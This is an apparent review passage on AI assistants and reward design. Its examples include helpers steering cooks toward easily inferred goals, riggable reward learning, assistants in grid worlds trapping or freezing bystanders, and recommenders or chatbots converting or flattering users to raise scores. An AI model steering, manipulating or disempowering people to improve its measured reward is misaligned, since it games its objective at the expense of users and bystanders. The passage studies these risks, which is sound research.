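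In an assistance game, a person sometimes gains by acting less efficiently to show the robot what they want. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. A person with θ = 0.52 slightly prefers paperclips, so two paperclips are worth 1.04 to them and one of each is worth 1. If they make two paperclips, a robot that assumes this is their best choice infers that θ is between 0.5 and 1 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If they make one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person gives up 0.04 on their own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

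Making their goal easy to infer can therefore be good for the person, and here they choose to do it. Their preference for paperclips stays at 0.52 throughout, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define θ as static. Newer work also keeps the goal fixed. For example, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) draws it once, at the start of the game.

*AssistanceZero* (2025) extended assistance games from about ten possible goals to about 10^400, in a game where a helper and a player build a structure that only the player knows. It trained helpers with eight different models of the player and tested each helper with all eight. Helpers trained with rational or Boltzmann-rational (noisily rational) models did worst, and those trained with models that combine planning with imitation of human play did best. Assuming that people are noisily rational is convenient, but it can leave a helper badly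 prepared for anyone who behaves differently.

### The block on the goal

Du and colleagues compared goal inference with empowerment on a simulated grid. A simulated person headed straight for a goal cell, but blocks too heavy for them to move stood in the way. The helper could see the person and the blocks but not the goal, and it could push a block into any free adjacent cell. A trial failed if the person hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

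The researchers ran 100 trials for each condition, with the person boxed in by four blocks at the center of the grid or by two in a corner. The step counts below cover only successful trials.

| Helper | Center: success | Center: steps | Corner: success | Corner: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal, every cell a candidate | 50% | 2.27 | 90% | 4.35 |
| Infers the goal, two candidates including the true one | 100% | 2.57 | 100% | 4.35 |
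| Infers the goal, two candidates without the true one | 55% | 3.3 | 92% | 4.51 |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% | 4.8 | 100% | 5.24 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 | 100% | 4.1 |

Inference was clearly better than empowerment when it chose from a short list of possible goals that included the true one. It always succeeded, and from the center it took a little over half as many steps. When the list included every cell, inference failed half the time from the center, while empowerment never failed.

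The failures all happened the same way. The helper was mistaken or unsure about the person's goal and pushed a block onto it. The person walked up to the block and waited, unable to go further. The helper learned only from the person's movements, so once the person stopped, it got no new evidence and had no reason to revise its guess or move the block. Both stayed still until time ran out.

This is an error of inference, not steering. The person wanted the same cell throughout, and the helper gained nothing by blocking it. More observations usually correct an error like this, but here the helper's own action had cut them off. A better model of the person might have restored them, because someone who stops beside a block and stays there strongly hints at what is under it. A real person would probably also point or complain, so the 50% shouldn't be read as an estimate for real homes.

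Du and colleagues suggest fixing this with a hybrid helper that switches from inferring the person's goal to maximizing their empowerment. A person next to a block has fewer places to go, so after switching, the helper would push the block away and uncover the goal. This requires an accurate measure of empowerment. When the researchers used the variance measure from their spacecraft study instead, the helper failed in 1% of the corner trials, which they attributed to the same mistake of blocking the goal.

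### Why steering could pay

Imagine a kitchen helper that works with many cooks. Half of them want dish A, which nobody mistakes for anything else after the first few steps, and the helper infers it correctly 95% of the time. The other half want dish B, which starts out like several other dishes, and the helper infers it correctly only 60% of the time. Cooks get their dish if the helper infers it correctly and otherwise get nothing. The helper's success rate is

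0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.775

Now suppose the helper can change what cooks want, perhaps by always having the ingredients for A ready on the counter. If it converts 80% of the cooks who wanted B, then 90% of all cooks want A and 10% want B:

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.915

Measured by what the cooks wanted originally, only those who have kept their first goal can succeed:

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.535

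The gap between the two scores widens as the helper gets better at converting people:

| Share of B-cooks converted | Success by current goals | Success by original goals |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| 40% | 0.845 | 0.655 |
| 80% | 0.915 | 0.535 |
| 100% | 0.950 | 0.475 |

This would be beneficiary tampering, which means raising the measured benefit by changing the beneficiary's preferences, beliefs or behavior instead of serving them. The score alone wouldn't reveal it, because a helper that left everyone's goals unchanged but learned to infer B correctly 88% of the time would also score 0.915, and all of its successes would come from helping people with goals they already had.

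Whether steering raises the helper's score depends on how designers measure success. If they use a fixed original goal, as in an assistance game, where θ can't change, converting a B-cook lowers the expected score because the chance of success drops from 60% to zero. If they use the person's current goal, each conversion adds 0.35 to the expected score at every later dinner. Suppose the helper fails a B-cook at five dinners in a row while it changes their habits. It loses 3 expected successes, 60% of five, and makes them up by the ninth dinner after that, so steering raises the total score only if the helper plans far enough ahead.

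Designers can include θ in a definition, but a program can't look up its value. A working helper's reward has to come from something it can observe, such as whether the person finishes the dish they are making or approves of the result. Both depend on the person's current goal. The same is true of the signals available to recommender systems, which can change what their users want.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) defines games in which the helper's actions affect what the person observes. Because what people observe influences what they do, a helper in such a game can alter the actions from which it infers the person's goal, even if the goal itself is fixed.

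Greater capability can strengthen or weaken the incentive to steer. The gain from a conversion is the difference between the two inference rates, here 0.95 − 0.60. If the helper gets better at recognizing B, the difference shrinks, and once the rates are equal there is nothing to gain. If it gets better at changing people's minds, steering becomes easier. A system that improves at both could end up with more or less incentive to steer, and this argument alone isn't enough to tell which.

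The original goal is also an imperfect standard. A cook who learns that the vegetables have gone bad has a good reason to give up on a stew, but a helper scored by the original goal would have no incentive to tell the cook. The reason the goal changed distinguishes this case from steering, and neither score depends on that reason.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) describe the general form of the problem in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They study an agent that learns what its reward function should be while acting to maximize it. The agent's learning process is the rule that turns a history of actions and observations into beliefs about the right reward function.

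A learning process is uninfluenceable if it only uncovers facts about the world that the agent doesn't control. There must be some fixed link between possible worlds and reward functions such that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where R is a reward function, h is the history, and the sum runs over the possible worlds μ. The agent's actions can affect how much it finds out about which world it is in, but they can't affect which reward function belongs to that world.

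A learning process is riggable if the expected reward function at the end of learning depends on the policy the agent follows, so the agent can change what it will learn on average.

In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Banking is easier to succeed in, so it yields a reward of 10, while medicine yields 1. If the child knows that the parents agree but not what they think, asking is uninfluenceable, because either parent would reveal the same fact. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, asking is riggable, because the child can choose the reward function by choosing whom to ask. The child then asks the mother, because banking yields the higher reward.

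The child would ask the mother even if doing so lost 1 point, because that would give 10 − 1 = 9, against 1 for asking the father. Yet for a child whose career is already settled, asking the father is better by a point, whichever career it is. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never chooses an option that is worse under every reward function, and that every riggable process leads to such a choice under some relabeling of its reward functions.

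In the kitchen example, a helper that treats a cook's current goal as the right one has a riggable learning process. If it leaves the cooks alone, the reward function it learns is on average 50% A and 50% B. If it converts 80% of the B-cooks, the average becomes 90% A and 10% B.

Armstrong and colleagues also ran the career example as a small grid world, in which the agent could walk to a parent to ask and then to the money or the stethoscope. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. In one version, both parents were certain to say doctor. Until it asked, the agent weighted the two careers equally, so it walked straight to the money without asking. It credited itself with a reward of 4.9, but by the correct reward function it had earned −0.1. A helper can therefore have a reason not to find out what someone wants if the answer would be hard to act on.

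Another version of the experiment is more like the kitchen example. Each parent was equally likely to say either career, and the father stood nearer. The process wasn't riggable, since the agent expected the same mix of answers from both parents. But when the parents disagreed, the answer it got still depended on whom it asked. The agent went to the father because this saved two steps, and it earned 5.2 as measured by the goal it learned from him. The researchers had stipulated that the mother's answer was correct, and by that standard it earned only 2.45. An agent that made the longer trip to the mother earned 5.0. The first agent therefore took its goal from the parent who was quicker to reach, even though it didn't persuade anyone or change anyone's goal.

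They repair this by defining the goal counterfactually. An agent told to maximize whatever reward function will be in an envelope in an hour can write that function itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is told instead to maximize the function that would have been there had nobody switched it on. Similarly, a kitchen helper built this way would serve the dish the cook would have wanted without it, so it would have no reason to change the cook's mind.

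Such a helper has to estimate what a person would want if it had never acted, which gets harder the longer the two have lived together. It also can't give weight to a change of mind that it caused by telling the person something true and useful. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers who want to keep correcting a helper have to accept some risk of rigging.

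### What experiments have shown

Researchers have argued that AI helpers may steer people toward easily inferred goals, but they have not shown this happening. They have built systems that make people's goals easier to infer, and some of these systems do so by limiting what people can do.

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. In the paper, a robot takes turns cooking with a person but doesn't know the recipe. It tries to bring about "critical decision points", moments when people with different goals would do different things. For example, salad and stew share many ingredients, so the robot fetches these and doesn't put anything in the bowl or the pan. Once it has used up the actions that suit both dishes, the person has to do something that suits only one, such as putting the kale in the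 pan.

The robot looks up to four moves ahead and considers both whether its actions would be useful for many recipes and how much it expects to learn, giving the second ten times as much weight. In simulations of 30 recipes, which took 18.7 steps on average when nothing went wrong, the pair needed 0.70 extra steps. They needed 7.02 extra steps when the robot simply sought the most information, and 11.0 when it updated its beliefs but didn't try to create situations that would reveal the goal.

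Leaving the cook fewer general actions therefore helped the cook, at least when the researchers scored the result against a fixed recipe. Ghose and colleagues assume that people don't switch goals during a task. The simulated cook followed a set recipe, and in the two trials with a real robot, one of the researchers played the cook. In one trial, the robot wrongly fetched strawberries and blueberries for a nut and chocolate parfait. Someone cooking at home might have decided to add the berries, and the robot's mistake would then have counted as a success by the cook's new goal, but the experiments didn't allow the cook to change recipes.

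The same paper uses the method in a game of hide-and-seek, where it helps the robot catch the person sooner. A person whose goal is easy to infer helps whoever is inferring it, and in this game that is the robot, the person's opponent.

Designers can also rearrange the surroundings in advance, which researchers call goal recognition design. In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) measure how hard a goal is to infer by the largest number of steps a person can take before revealing it. This number is 8 if the routes to two rooms share an eight-step hallway, and 0 if a wall forces people to set off in different directions. Their program looks for cells to block or unblock to lower this number.

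They tested the resulting layouts with 200 online workers, each of whom walked through 30 small grids to goals the researchers had assigned. The program could make up to 20 changes per grid. It worked best when it used a model trained on earlier players. That model predicted 84% of players' moves in new data, while assuming that people take the shortest path predicted 71%. In these layouts, workers with different goals shared fewer moves, and a standard Bayesian program inferred their goals more accurately.

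The quantity being minimized doesn't account for how far the person must walk, how many routes they have left, or whether a bystander needs a blocked route. In the extreme case, the layout that makes a person's goal easiest to infer is one where they can reach only one goal. Kasumba and colleagues avoid this in their cooking tests by rejecting any layout that puts an object out of reach. A helper that learned by trial and error to make people's goals easy to infer would need a similar rule, and its designers would have to think of it beforehand.

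A third approach changes how people express what they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train AI systems, people compare pairs of behaviors and a program infers the reward function that best explains their choices. The program has to assume a rule for how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could get people to follow the assumed rule.

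The experiments used a driving game and two main rules for choosing between stretches of driving. Under the first, people prefer the stretch that earns more points. Under the second, they prefer the one with fewer bad decisions, so they choose a stretch where the driver heads straight for a distant prize over one where the driver turns back to pick up a coin. Some participants saw the relevant number for each stretch, while others learned to calculate it. Both groups' choices fitted the intended rule significantly better than a control group's.

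Participants trained to count points followed that rule more closely, but the reward functions inferred from their choices led to comparatively poor driving. Training people to judge decisions instead improved the inferred reward functions. In a further test, participants learned a rule in one game and made their choices in another. The training carried over for counting points but not for judging decisions, probably because the second rule had tired people out. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught everyone the game's true scoring and did not intend to change it, so the training changed how people reported a goal rather than the goal itself.

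Merely believing a prediction may also change what people do. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) concludes that AI prediction can affect how people reason about their own future actions, and that this can reinforce itself. A helper that announces its guess might therefore make it come true, and so steer people without planning to. However, the study concerns people's responses to prediction and doesn't involve a helper that is rewarded when its guesses succeed.

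A direct test would have people choose freely between two goals, one much easier to infer than the other, and write down their choice before they meet the helper. Researchers would train one helper to achieve the person's current goal and another to achieve the goal the person wrote down, each over a short and a long horizon. If helpers steer people, more people should end up with the easier-to-infer goal under the first helper than under the second, and the difference should be larger over the long horizon.

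## Helping one person at a bystander's expense

An assistant can do exactly what its user needs and still make things worse for someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in small simulated worlds with two proxies for care, empowerment and goal inference. Assistants that learned to help one person reduced a bystander's control over their own future in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the proxy and on what the assistant could do.

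The paper gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet. The assistant's reward stays the same when the team loses a room, so this can happen without the assistant intending it or even knowing about it.

### Measuring what the bystander loses

Bystander disempowerment is the fall in a bystander's effective empowerment when a trained assistant replaces a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random:

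D = J(random assistant) − J(trained assistant)

J is the bystander's effective empowerment summed over an episode, with later steps weighted less. If D is above zero, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

Suppose a bystander in a hallway can step left, step right or stay put, and does each equally often. The three actions lead to three different places, which gives 1.58 bits. If the assistant leaves a box on the right, stepping right and staying put leave the bystander in the same place, which gives only 0.92 bits.

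Earlier measures of side effects often check which states remain reachable. Yang and colleagues argue that this misses some losses, because a place may count as reachable even if a person can get there only when someone else brings them. If an assistant opens one of two doors at random, ignoring which one a bystander wants, the bystander can still end up in either room. Reachability hasn't changed, but the bystander's choice now carries 0 bits of information about which room they end up in.

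The paper's theorem gives a condition under which an assistant must disempower a bystander. It concerns trade-off actions, which leave the user with more empowerment than the reference assistant would and the bystander with less, counting later effects as well as immediate ones. Let δ be the least that any such action costs the bystander, and let η be how much more often the trained assistant takes these actions than the reference assistant does, added up over the episode. Let ε be the most that the bystander can gain from everything else the assistant does. The bystander loses overall if

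η × δ > ε

If the assistant takes ten extra trade-off actions and the bystander loses at least 0.3 bits from each, the total loss is at least 3 bits. If the assistant's other actions give back at most 2 bits, the bystander ends up at least 1 bit worse off.

This result is nearly trivial, because losses exceed gains whenever the losses are large enough. The size of the user's gain doesn't appear in the inequality. It matters only because it gives the assistant a reason to choose such actions, and we would need an experiment, not the theorem, to learn how often a real assistant will find them.

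### The Disempower-Grid experiments

Yang and colleagues built a set of test environments called Disempower-Grid and generated 400 layouts on 5-by-5 grids. Each layout contains a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander are programs that each take the shortest route to a goal cell, earn a point when they arrive, and then get a new goal somewhere else. Neither one's points depend on the other's, so they compete only for room to move.

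The researchers trained assistants on two objectives. The first rewards the assistant for the user's empowerment, without telling it anyone's goal. The second, called goal inference, rewards it for getting the user to their goal. According to the paper's appendix, the assistant trained on the second objective knows the user's goal, so wrong guesses about that goal can't explain what it does to the bystander.

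They also varied the assistant's capability over four levels. At the lowest level, it has a body that takes up a cell and can move only the boxes next to it. At the highest, it has no body, can move any box on the grid, and can freeze the bystander in place for a short time. These are the percentages of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander:

| Assistant's capability | Empowerment | Goal inference |
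|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (lowest) | 43% | 49% |
| Level 2 | 56% | 61% |
| Level 3 | 31% | 58% |
| Level 4 (highest) | 27% | 96% |

At the two lower levels, the results for the two objectives differ by only 5 or 6 points, which could be chance. At the highest level they differ by 69 points, even though both assistants have the same powers. To predict reliably what an assistant will do to a bystander, one therefore needs to know its objective as well as its powers.

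The percentages count layouts, so they don't show how much the bystander lost in each. They also depend on how the program generates layouts. It starts the user in a tight space surrounded by boxes and keeps the other boxes off the bystander's shortest path. This makes the assistant's effect easier to see, because the bystander starts with a clear route. But it also gives the user a lot to gain from moved boxes and the bystander a lot to lose, which isn't true of every shared space.

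Effective empowerment is supposed to reflect how everyone actually behaves, but the program that computes the scores only estimates it roughly. It tries each of a person's possible first moves, has everyone, including the assistant, move at random after that, and records where the person ends up. The score therefore reflects the boxes and walls around the person at that moment, but not what the assistant is about to do. If an assistant always shut the bystander's exit at the last second, the bystander's score would stay high until the exit closed.

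### Blocking, trapping and freezing

The assistants disempowered bystanders in four ways. An assistant with a body could stand on the bystander's goal or create a bottleneck by pushing a box into a narrow passage. Some assistants trapped the bystander behind boxes, and some froze the bystander.

An earlier version of the paper describes a bottleneck in a layout that the researchers designed by hand. The assistant pushed a box to the right to make room for the user, and the box shut the bystander in a hallway. The assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside, and it could have pulled the box back afterward, but it did neither. Clearing the hallway would have hindered the user little or not at all, but the assistant had no reason to do it.

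Whether leaving a bystander trapped counts as harm depends on what the assistant is compared with. An assistant that acts randomly shoves boxes around and sometimes frees a trapped bystander by luck. An assistant that attends only to the user leaves the bystander worse off than the random one would, but no worse off than one that stands still, provided the boxes were already there when it arrived. People disagree about whether failing to help a stranger is the same as hurting them, and choosing a random baseline settles that question without an argument.

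The most striking number in the table comes from freezing, which the goal-inference assistant used and the empowerment assistant did not. The two probably differ because their objectives reward different things, though this is still a hypothesis, for Yang and colleagues as well. An assistant trying to get the user to one particular cell benefits from keeping the route clear, and a frozen bystander can't wander into it. Empowerment doesn't favor any one route. Another person nearby takes away only a few of the user's options, and freezing that person might keep them in the way for longer. If this explanation is right, the goal-inference assistant should rarely freeze a bystander whose path never crosses the user's.

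The earlier version of the paper complicates this explanation. In one hand-designed layout, an assistant trained only on the user's empowerment also learned to freeze the bystander for four steps at a time, increasingly often as training went on. As freezing increased, the user's empowerment rose and the bystander's fell. So training on the user's empowerment can reward freezing in some layouts, even if it seldom does in the generated ones.

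### Too much optimization, or a missing person

The test for a Goodhart failure concerns only the good of the beneficiary, who here is the user. A helper can therefore disempower a bystander without a Goodhart failure in this sense.

The results under empowerment give little support for the idea that a proxy for the user's good stops serving both people once the assistant becomes capable enough. As the assistant became more capable, the share of layouts in which it disempowered the bystander rose from 43% to 56%, then fell to 31% and 27%. An assistant that can move any box may be able to free the user without blocking anyone, while one that can reach only nearby boxes has to settle for worse moves. The harm seems to come from the reward leaving out the bystander, and whether this omission hurts them depends on where the boxes happen to be.

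Under goal inference, the rate jumps at the highest level, which looks more like harm that grows with capability. But the levels differ in the kinds of action available as well as in the assistant's ability to pursue its objective. A freeze button, for example, gives the assistant a new way to treat a person as an obstacle. A cleaner test would keep the actions the same and vary only how well or how far ahead the assistant plans.

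Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem helps explain the contrast, since it applies when everything people value competes for the same resources. In many of the grids, both people have room to move, so the bystander's freedom doesn't hinder the user. When the bystander can get in the user's way, that freedom competes with the user's progress, and freezing the bystander helps the user.

Limiting what the assistant can do doesn't reliably protect the bystander either. In the hand-designed layouts, an assistant that could only push boxes helped the user less than one that could also pull them, but it disempowered the bystander to a similar degree. The push-only assistant also couldn't undo a push that had gone wrong.

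### Rewarding the assistant for both people's empowerment

The obvious repair is to include the bystander in the objective. Yang and colleagues tested joint empowerment, which rewards the assistant for the sum of the two people's empowerment:

R = E(user) + E(bystander)

One test used 110 versions of a single layout, which differed only in the positions of the goal and of a key that a person had to pick up before entering the goal. An assistant trained on the user's empowerment alone disempowered the bystander in 106 of them (96%). In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't push a box to block it. The rate was only 27% to 56% in the generated layouts, which shows that the floor plan matters a lot and that a narrow hallway creates the problem almost regardless of what the two people want.

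In those 106 layouts, the joint assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the other 48%. (An appendix to the earlier version reverses this split, with a rise in 51 layouts and none in 55.) The changes were small. Where the bystander's empowerment rose, it was about 2% higher than with a random assistant. Elsewhere it was about 0.6% lower, which could be chance. The repair therefore mostly prevented the loss, although the researchers had expected it not to work.

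Across the 106 layouts, the user earned significantly less reward with this assistant than with one devoted to them, while the bystander earned significantly more. In the original layout, both still did better than with a random assistant.

Suppose a move would give the user 0.4 bits of empowerment and take 0.5 from the bystander. An assistant that maximizes only the user's empowerment makes the move, but a joint assistant, which maximizes the sum of both people's empowerment, doesn't. If the move instead gives the user 0.5 bits and takes 0.4 from the bystander, the joint assistant makes it too. Maximizing the sum therefore keeps the bystander's loss smaller than the user's gain, but doesn't prevent the loss.

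Designers could multiply the bystander's term by a weight between 0 and 1, so that the assistant favors its user without ignoring everyone else. At a weight of one half, the assistant would make the first move, since 0.4 − 0.25 is positive. Yang and colleagues mention weighted sums but don't test them, and they leave open whose interests an assistant should serve. That choice gets harder with more people, since in an office of ten with equal weights, the assistant's owner accounts for a tenth of its objective. Estimating the others' empowerment would also require the assistant to know what each of them can do, which Yang and colleagues consider potentially unrealistic.

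Proposals to include other people in an agent's objective predate these experiments. *Be Considerate* (2021) proposes that an agent with a possibly incomplete objective should consider the future welfare and continued agency of others around it, and lets designers give some individuals or groups more consideration than others. Heitzig and Potham go further, with an objective that combines the power of everyone affected instead of centering on a single user.

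The simulated people in the grids follow fixed rules, so the bystander never complains or learns to avoid the assistant, and the user never tells it to stop. Yang and colleagues chose this simplification to show that disempowerment can arise even in the simplest setting. Real people might tolerate less. They might also adapt in ways that hide the problem, for example by no longer trying to book the meeting room.

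### Assistants built for a single user

Developers have built most language models around one person. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, call this the single-user assumption. They screened 3,470 records and kept 58 studies in which an assistant built for one user came to involve other people. For example, an assistant might reveal one person's stored data to another, or treat a visitor's speech as an instruction from its owner. The review included only studies that traced such a risk, so it can't show how often involving other people leads to harm.

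Part of the cause is that standard chat systems have one slot for human messages, so developers who want an assistant to serve several people have to paste everyone's requests into that slot with names attached. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models this way, with simulated colleagues of different rank. Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when the requests conflicted. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 92.4% to 82.0% for the open model Qwen3.5-397B. A bystander sends no message and has no rank, whereas these colleagues could state what they wanted, and the benchmark gave the model a rule for whose request came first.

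*When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) studies models that play a doctor or a vet and advise a caregiver about a patient. It uses the term "third-party sycophancy" for going along with what the caregiver prefers at the expense of proper care for the patient. The patient is the intended beneficiary, so an assistant rewarded for satisfying the user is optimized for the wrong person. For some eldercare cases, the study compares what models advise when the patient expresses a poor preference and when a caregiver expresses the same one. This helps separate respect for a patient's own choices from deference to the user.

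Helping one person doesn't have to harm anyone else. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu et al., 2026) reports negotiation experiments in which an AI delegate that bargained for one participant left the others with equal or greater gains, because it improved the deals available to everyone. But people in a negotiation can turn down an offer that would make them worse off, and the bystander in the hallway has no such choice about the box.

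Too much concern for others can also be a fault. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected the question of whether agents that talk to others on a person's behalf stay loyal to that person. In a salary negotiation, an agent that gave equal weight to everyone's interests would serve the employee poorly.

People without an assistant may even end up better off than those with one. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a traffic game in which a warning that others might follow a routing tip led GPT agents to crowd onto one road and leave the alternative nearly empty. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes, compared with 44 for the people.

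## Recommenders and chatbots that change what their users want

A video app scores its recommendations by what people click on, and developers often train chatbots on the answers people rate highly. In both cases, the score comes from the person the system is meant to serve, so the system could raise its score by changing what that person wants. This is beneficiary tampering, as in the example of the hypothetical kitchen helper, but recommenders and chatbots already have hundreds of millions of users.

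The evidence that recommenders and chatbots change what their users want is uneven. Mathematical models show that common training objectives can reward a system for changing its users, and simulated recommenders learn to change them. Experiments on real platforms show that a feed can shift political attitudes. No published experiment appears to have shown that a deployed recommender learned to shift attitudes because doing so kept people on the site.

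### A model in which the person's judgment can change

In an assistance game, what the person wants is fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their model has the usual states and actions, plus a "cognitive state" θ, which covers anything in the person that affects how they judge events, such as tastes, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's actions can move the person from one cognitive state to another:

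T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The transition function gives the probability that action a, taken in situation s with a person in cognitive state θ, leads to situation s′ and cognitive state θ′. Because the person's cognitive state can change, the same event can have different values depending on whether their past, present or future self judges it.

In the paper's main example, an app can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone for a step turns him back. These are the values that each version of Bob gives to the app's two actions:

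| | App leaves Bob alone | App shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the app's reward at each step is the value that Bob gives to its action at that moment. Over n steps, leaving him alone earns 10n. Showing him conspiracy theories every time costs 100 at the first step, when he still objects, and earns 100 at each later one:

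−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

Over two steps, converting Bob earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, conversion earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 30, and conversion stays ahead over any longer period. Over ten steps, conversion earns 800 and leaving him alone earns 100. By the original Bob's judgment, the ten steps with conversion are worth −1,000.

Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward and argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning use something close to it. Each click reflects the user's tastes at that moment, and the training adds up the clicks. Policies that convert Bob score higher, so training favors them even if nobody tells the app to convert him.

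Even if the numbers are right, concluding that converted Bob is better off and that the app should convert him assumes that rewards add up over time and that a point for original Bob is worth the same as a point for converted Bob. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Original Bob could object more strongly, but to prevent his conversion over ten steps, he would have to assign the first step a penalty above 800. Converted Bob could then raise his own numbers, and the two could keep doing this forever.

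### Scoring by earlier or later preferences

The initial-reward objective is meant to remove the incentive by scoring everything by the preferences the person started with. It protects Bob if he starts out opposed to conspiracy theories. But if he already believes in them when he starts using the app, the app keeps showing them to him. If he then happens to return to his earlier views, the best policy under this objective is to convert him again, even though he now objects.

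Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning Bob's preferences every few months might not help, because if the app has kept him in one frame of mind, he may ask to stay in it. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a client named Charlie likes to hear while he still endorses his unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot then encourages those patterns, even if he would have come to question them without the chatbot.

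Scoring an assistant by a user's initial preferences can also push the user away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. If he becomes one, he will hate it. An assistant that serves his original ambition keeps encouraging him to write, even after his preferences change and he values each step as a poet at −10. The change doesn't raise the assistant's score, but the assistant still causes it by helping him become a poet.

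The opposite choice is to score everything by the person's preferences at the end. This gives the app even more freedom to convert Bob. Converting him scores higher even over a single step, because he then values what the app did at 100 if it converted him and at 10 if it left him alone. Carroll and colleagues compare this with the usual way of training chatbots from human feedback, in which people judge an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters readers, sounds authoritative or hides something can sway their judgment before they rate it.

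### What a shorter horizon changes

Bob's app leaves him alone if it counts rewards only two steps ahead, which suggests keeping horizons short. An app can't learn a thirty-step plan for changing someone if its training episodes last ten steps. And when influencing someone lowers the reward at first, a short horizon leaves too little time to make up the loss.

A theorem in the paper considers a person with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other, in a world without chance. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could without it, then every optimal policy makes the change when the horizon is long enough. Even one extra minute of viewing a day would eventually make up for the reward lost while changing someone's tastes.

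Some kinds of influence earn a recommender the most reward over a short horizon. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust the site less afterward. A recommender that counts only the next click will choose that headline, while one with a longer horizon will also count the later clicks it loses. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon could reward encouraging compulsive use, which takes time to develop. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence is optimal for every odd horizon and suboptimal for every even one.

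The planning horizon is one of the three sources of optimization pressure. Shortening it makes influence on users' preferences less likely only when the benefits to the system arrive later than the disadvantages. A designer who shortens the horizon to prevent one kind of influence may make another kind worthwhile for the system.

### Eight objectives and what they get wrong

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgment scores each step. The table gives the best policy under each objective for Bob, the would-be poet, and a site that can show either news or clickbait. Bob and the poet start with their original preferences.

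| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Bob | Poet | News site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at that moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | The person at the end | Converts him | Encourages him to write | News |
| Initial | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Encourages him to write | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Encourages him to write | Clickbait |
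| Constrained real-time | The person at that moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
| Myopic | The person at that moment, one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Encourages him to write | Clickbait |
| Privileged | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Unambiguous | Every version the person could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

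Only the constrained objective and the unambiguous objective behave well in all three cases. The constrained objective maximizes real-time reward but rules out any policy under which the person's preferences develop differently than they would have without the system. The unambiguous objective allows a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as having no system. Among those policies, it picks one that can't be made better for one version without being made worse for another.

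Both objectives achieve this mainly by making the system do nothing. Original Bob objects to any conspiracy theories and converted Bob objects to their absence, so inaction is the only policy that passes the unanimity test. A language tutor could pass if the student wants to learn beforehand and is glad afterward to have learned. When the earlier and later selves disagree, as they might over leaving a religion or giving up drinking, the system cannot intervene.

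Unanimity doesn't guarantee acceptable influence either. In another example from the paper, an assistant persuades a man to drink more water by making him anxious about dehydration. Every version of him rates this at least as highly as being left alone, so the unambiguous objective selects it. Carroll and colleagues say they find this influence hard to judge.

Carroll and colleagues built these tiny examples to show that each objective can fail, so the examples don't show how often failures would occur. But the model makes the designer's task easier than it really is by assuming that the designer knows every version of the person and what would bring each one about, and the versions still disagree.

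### Simulated recommenders

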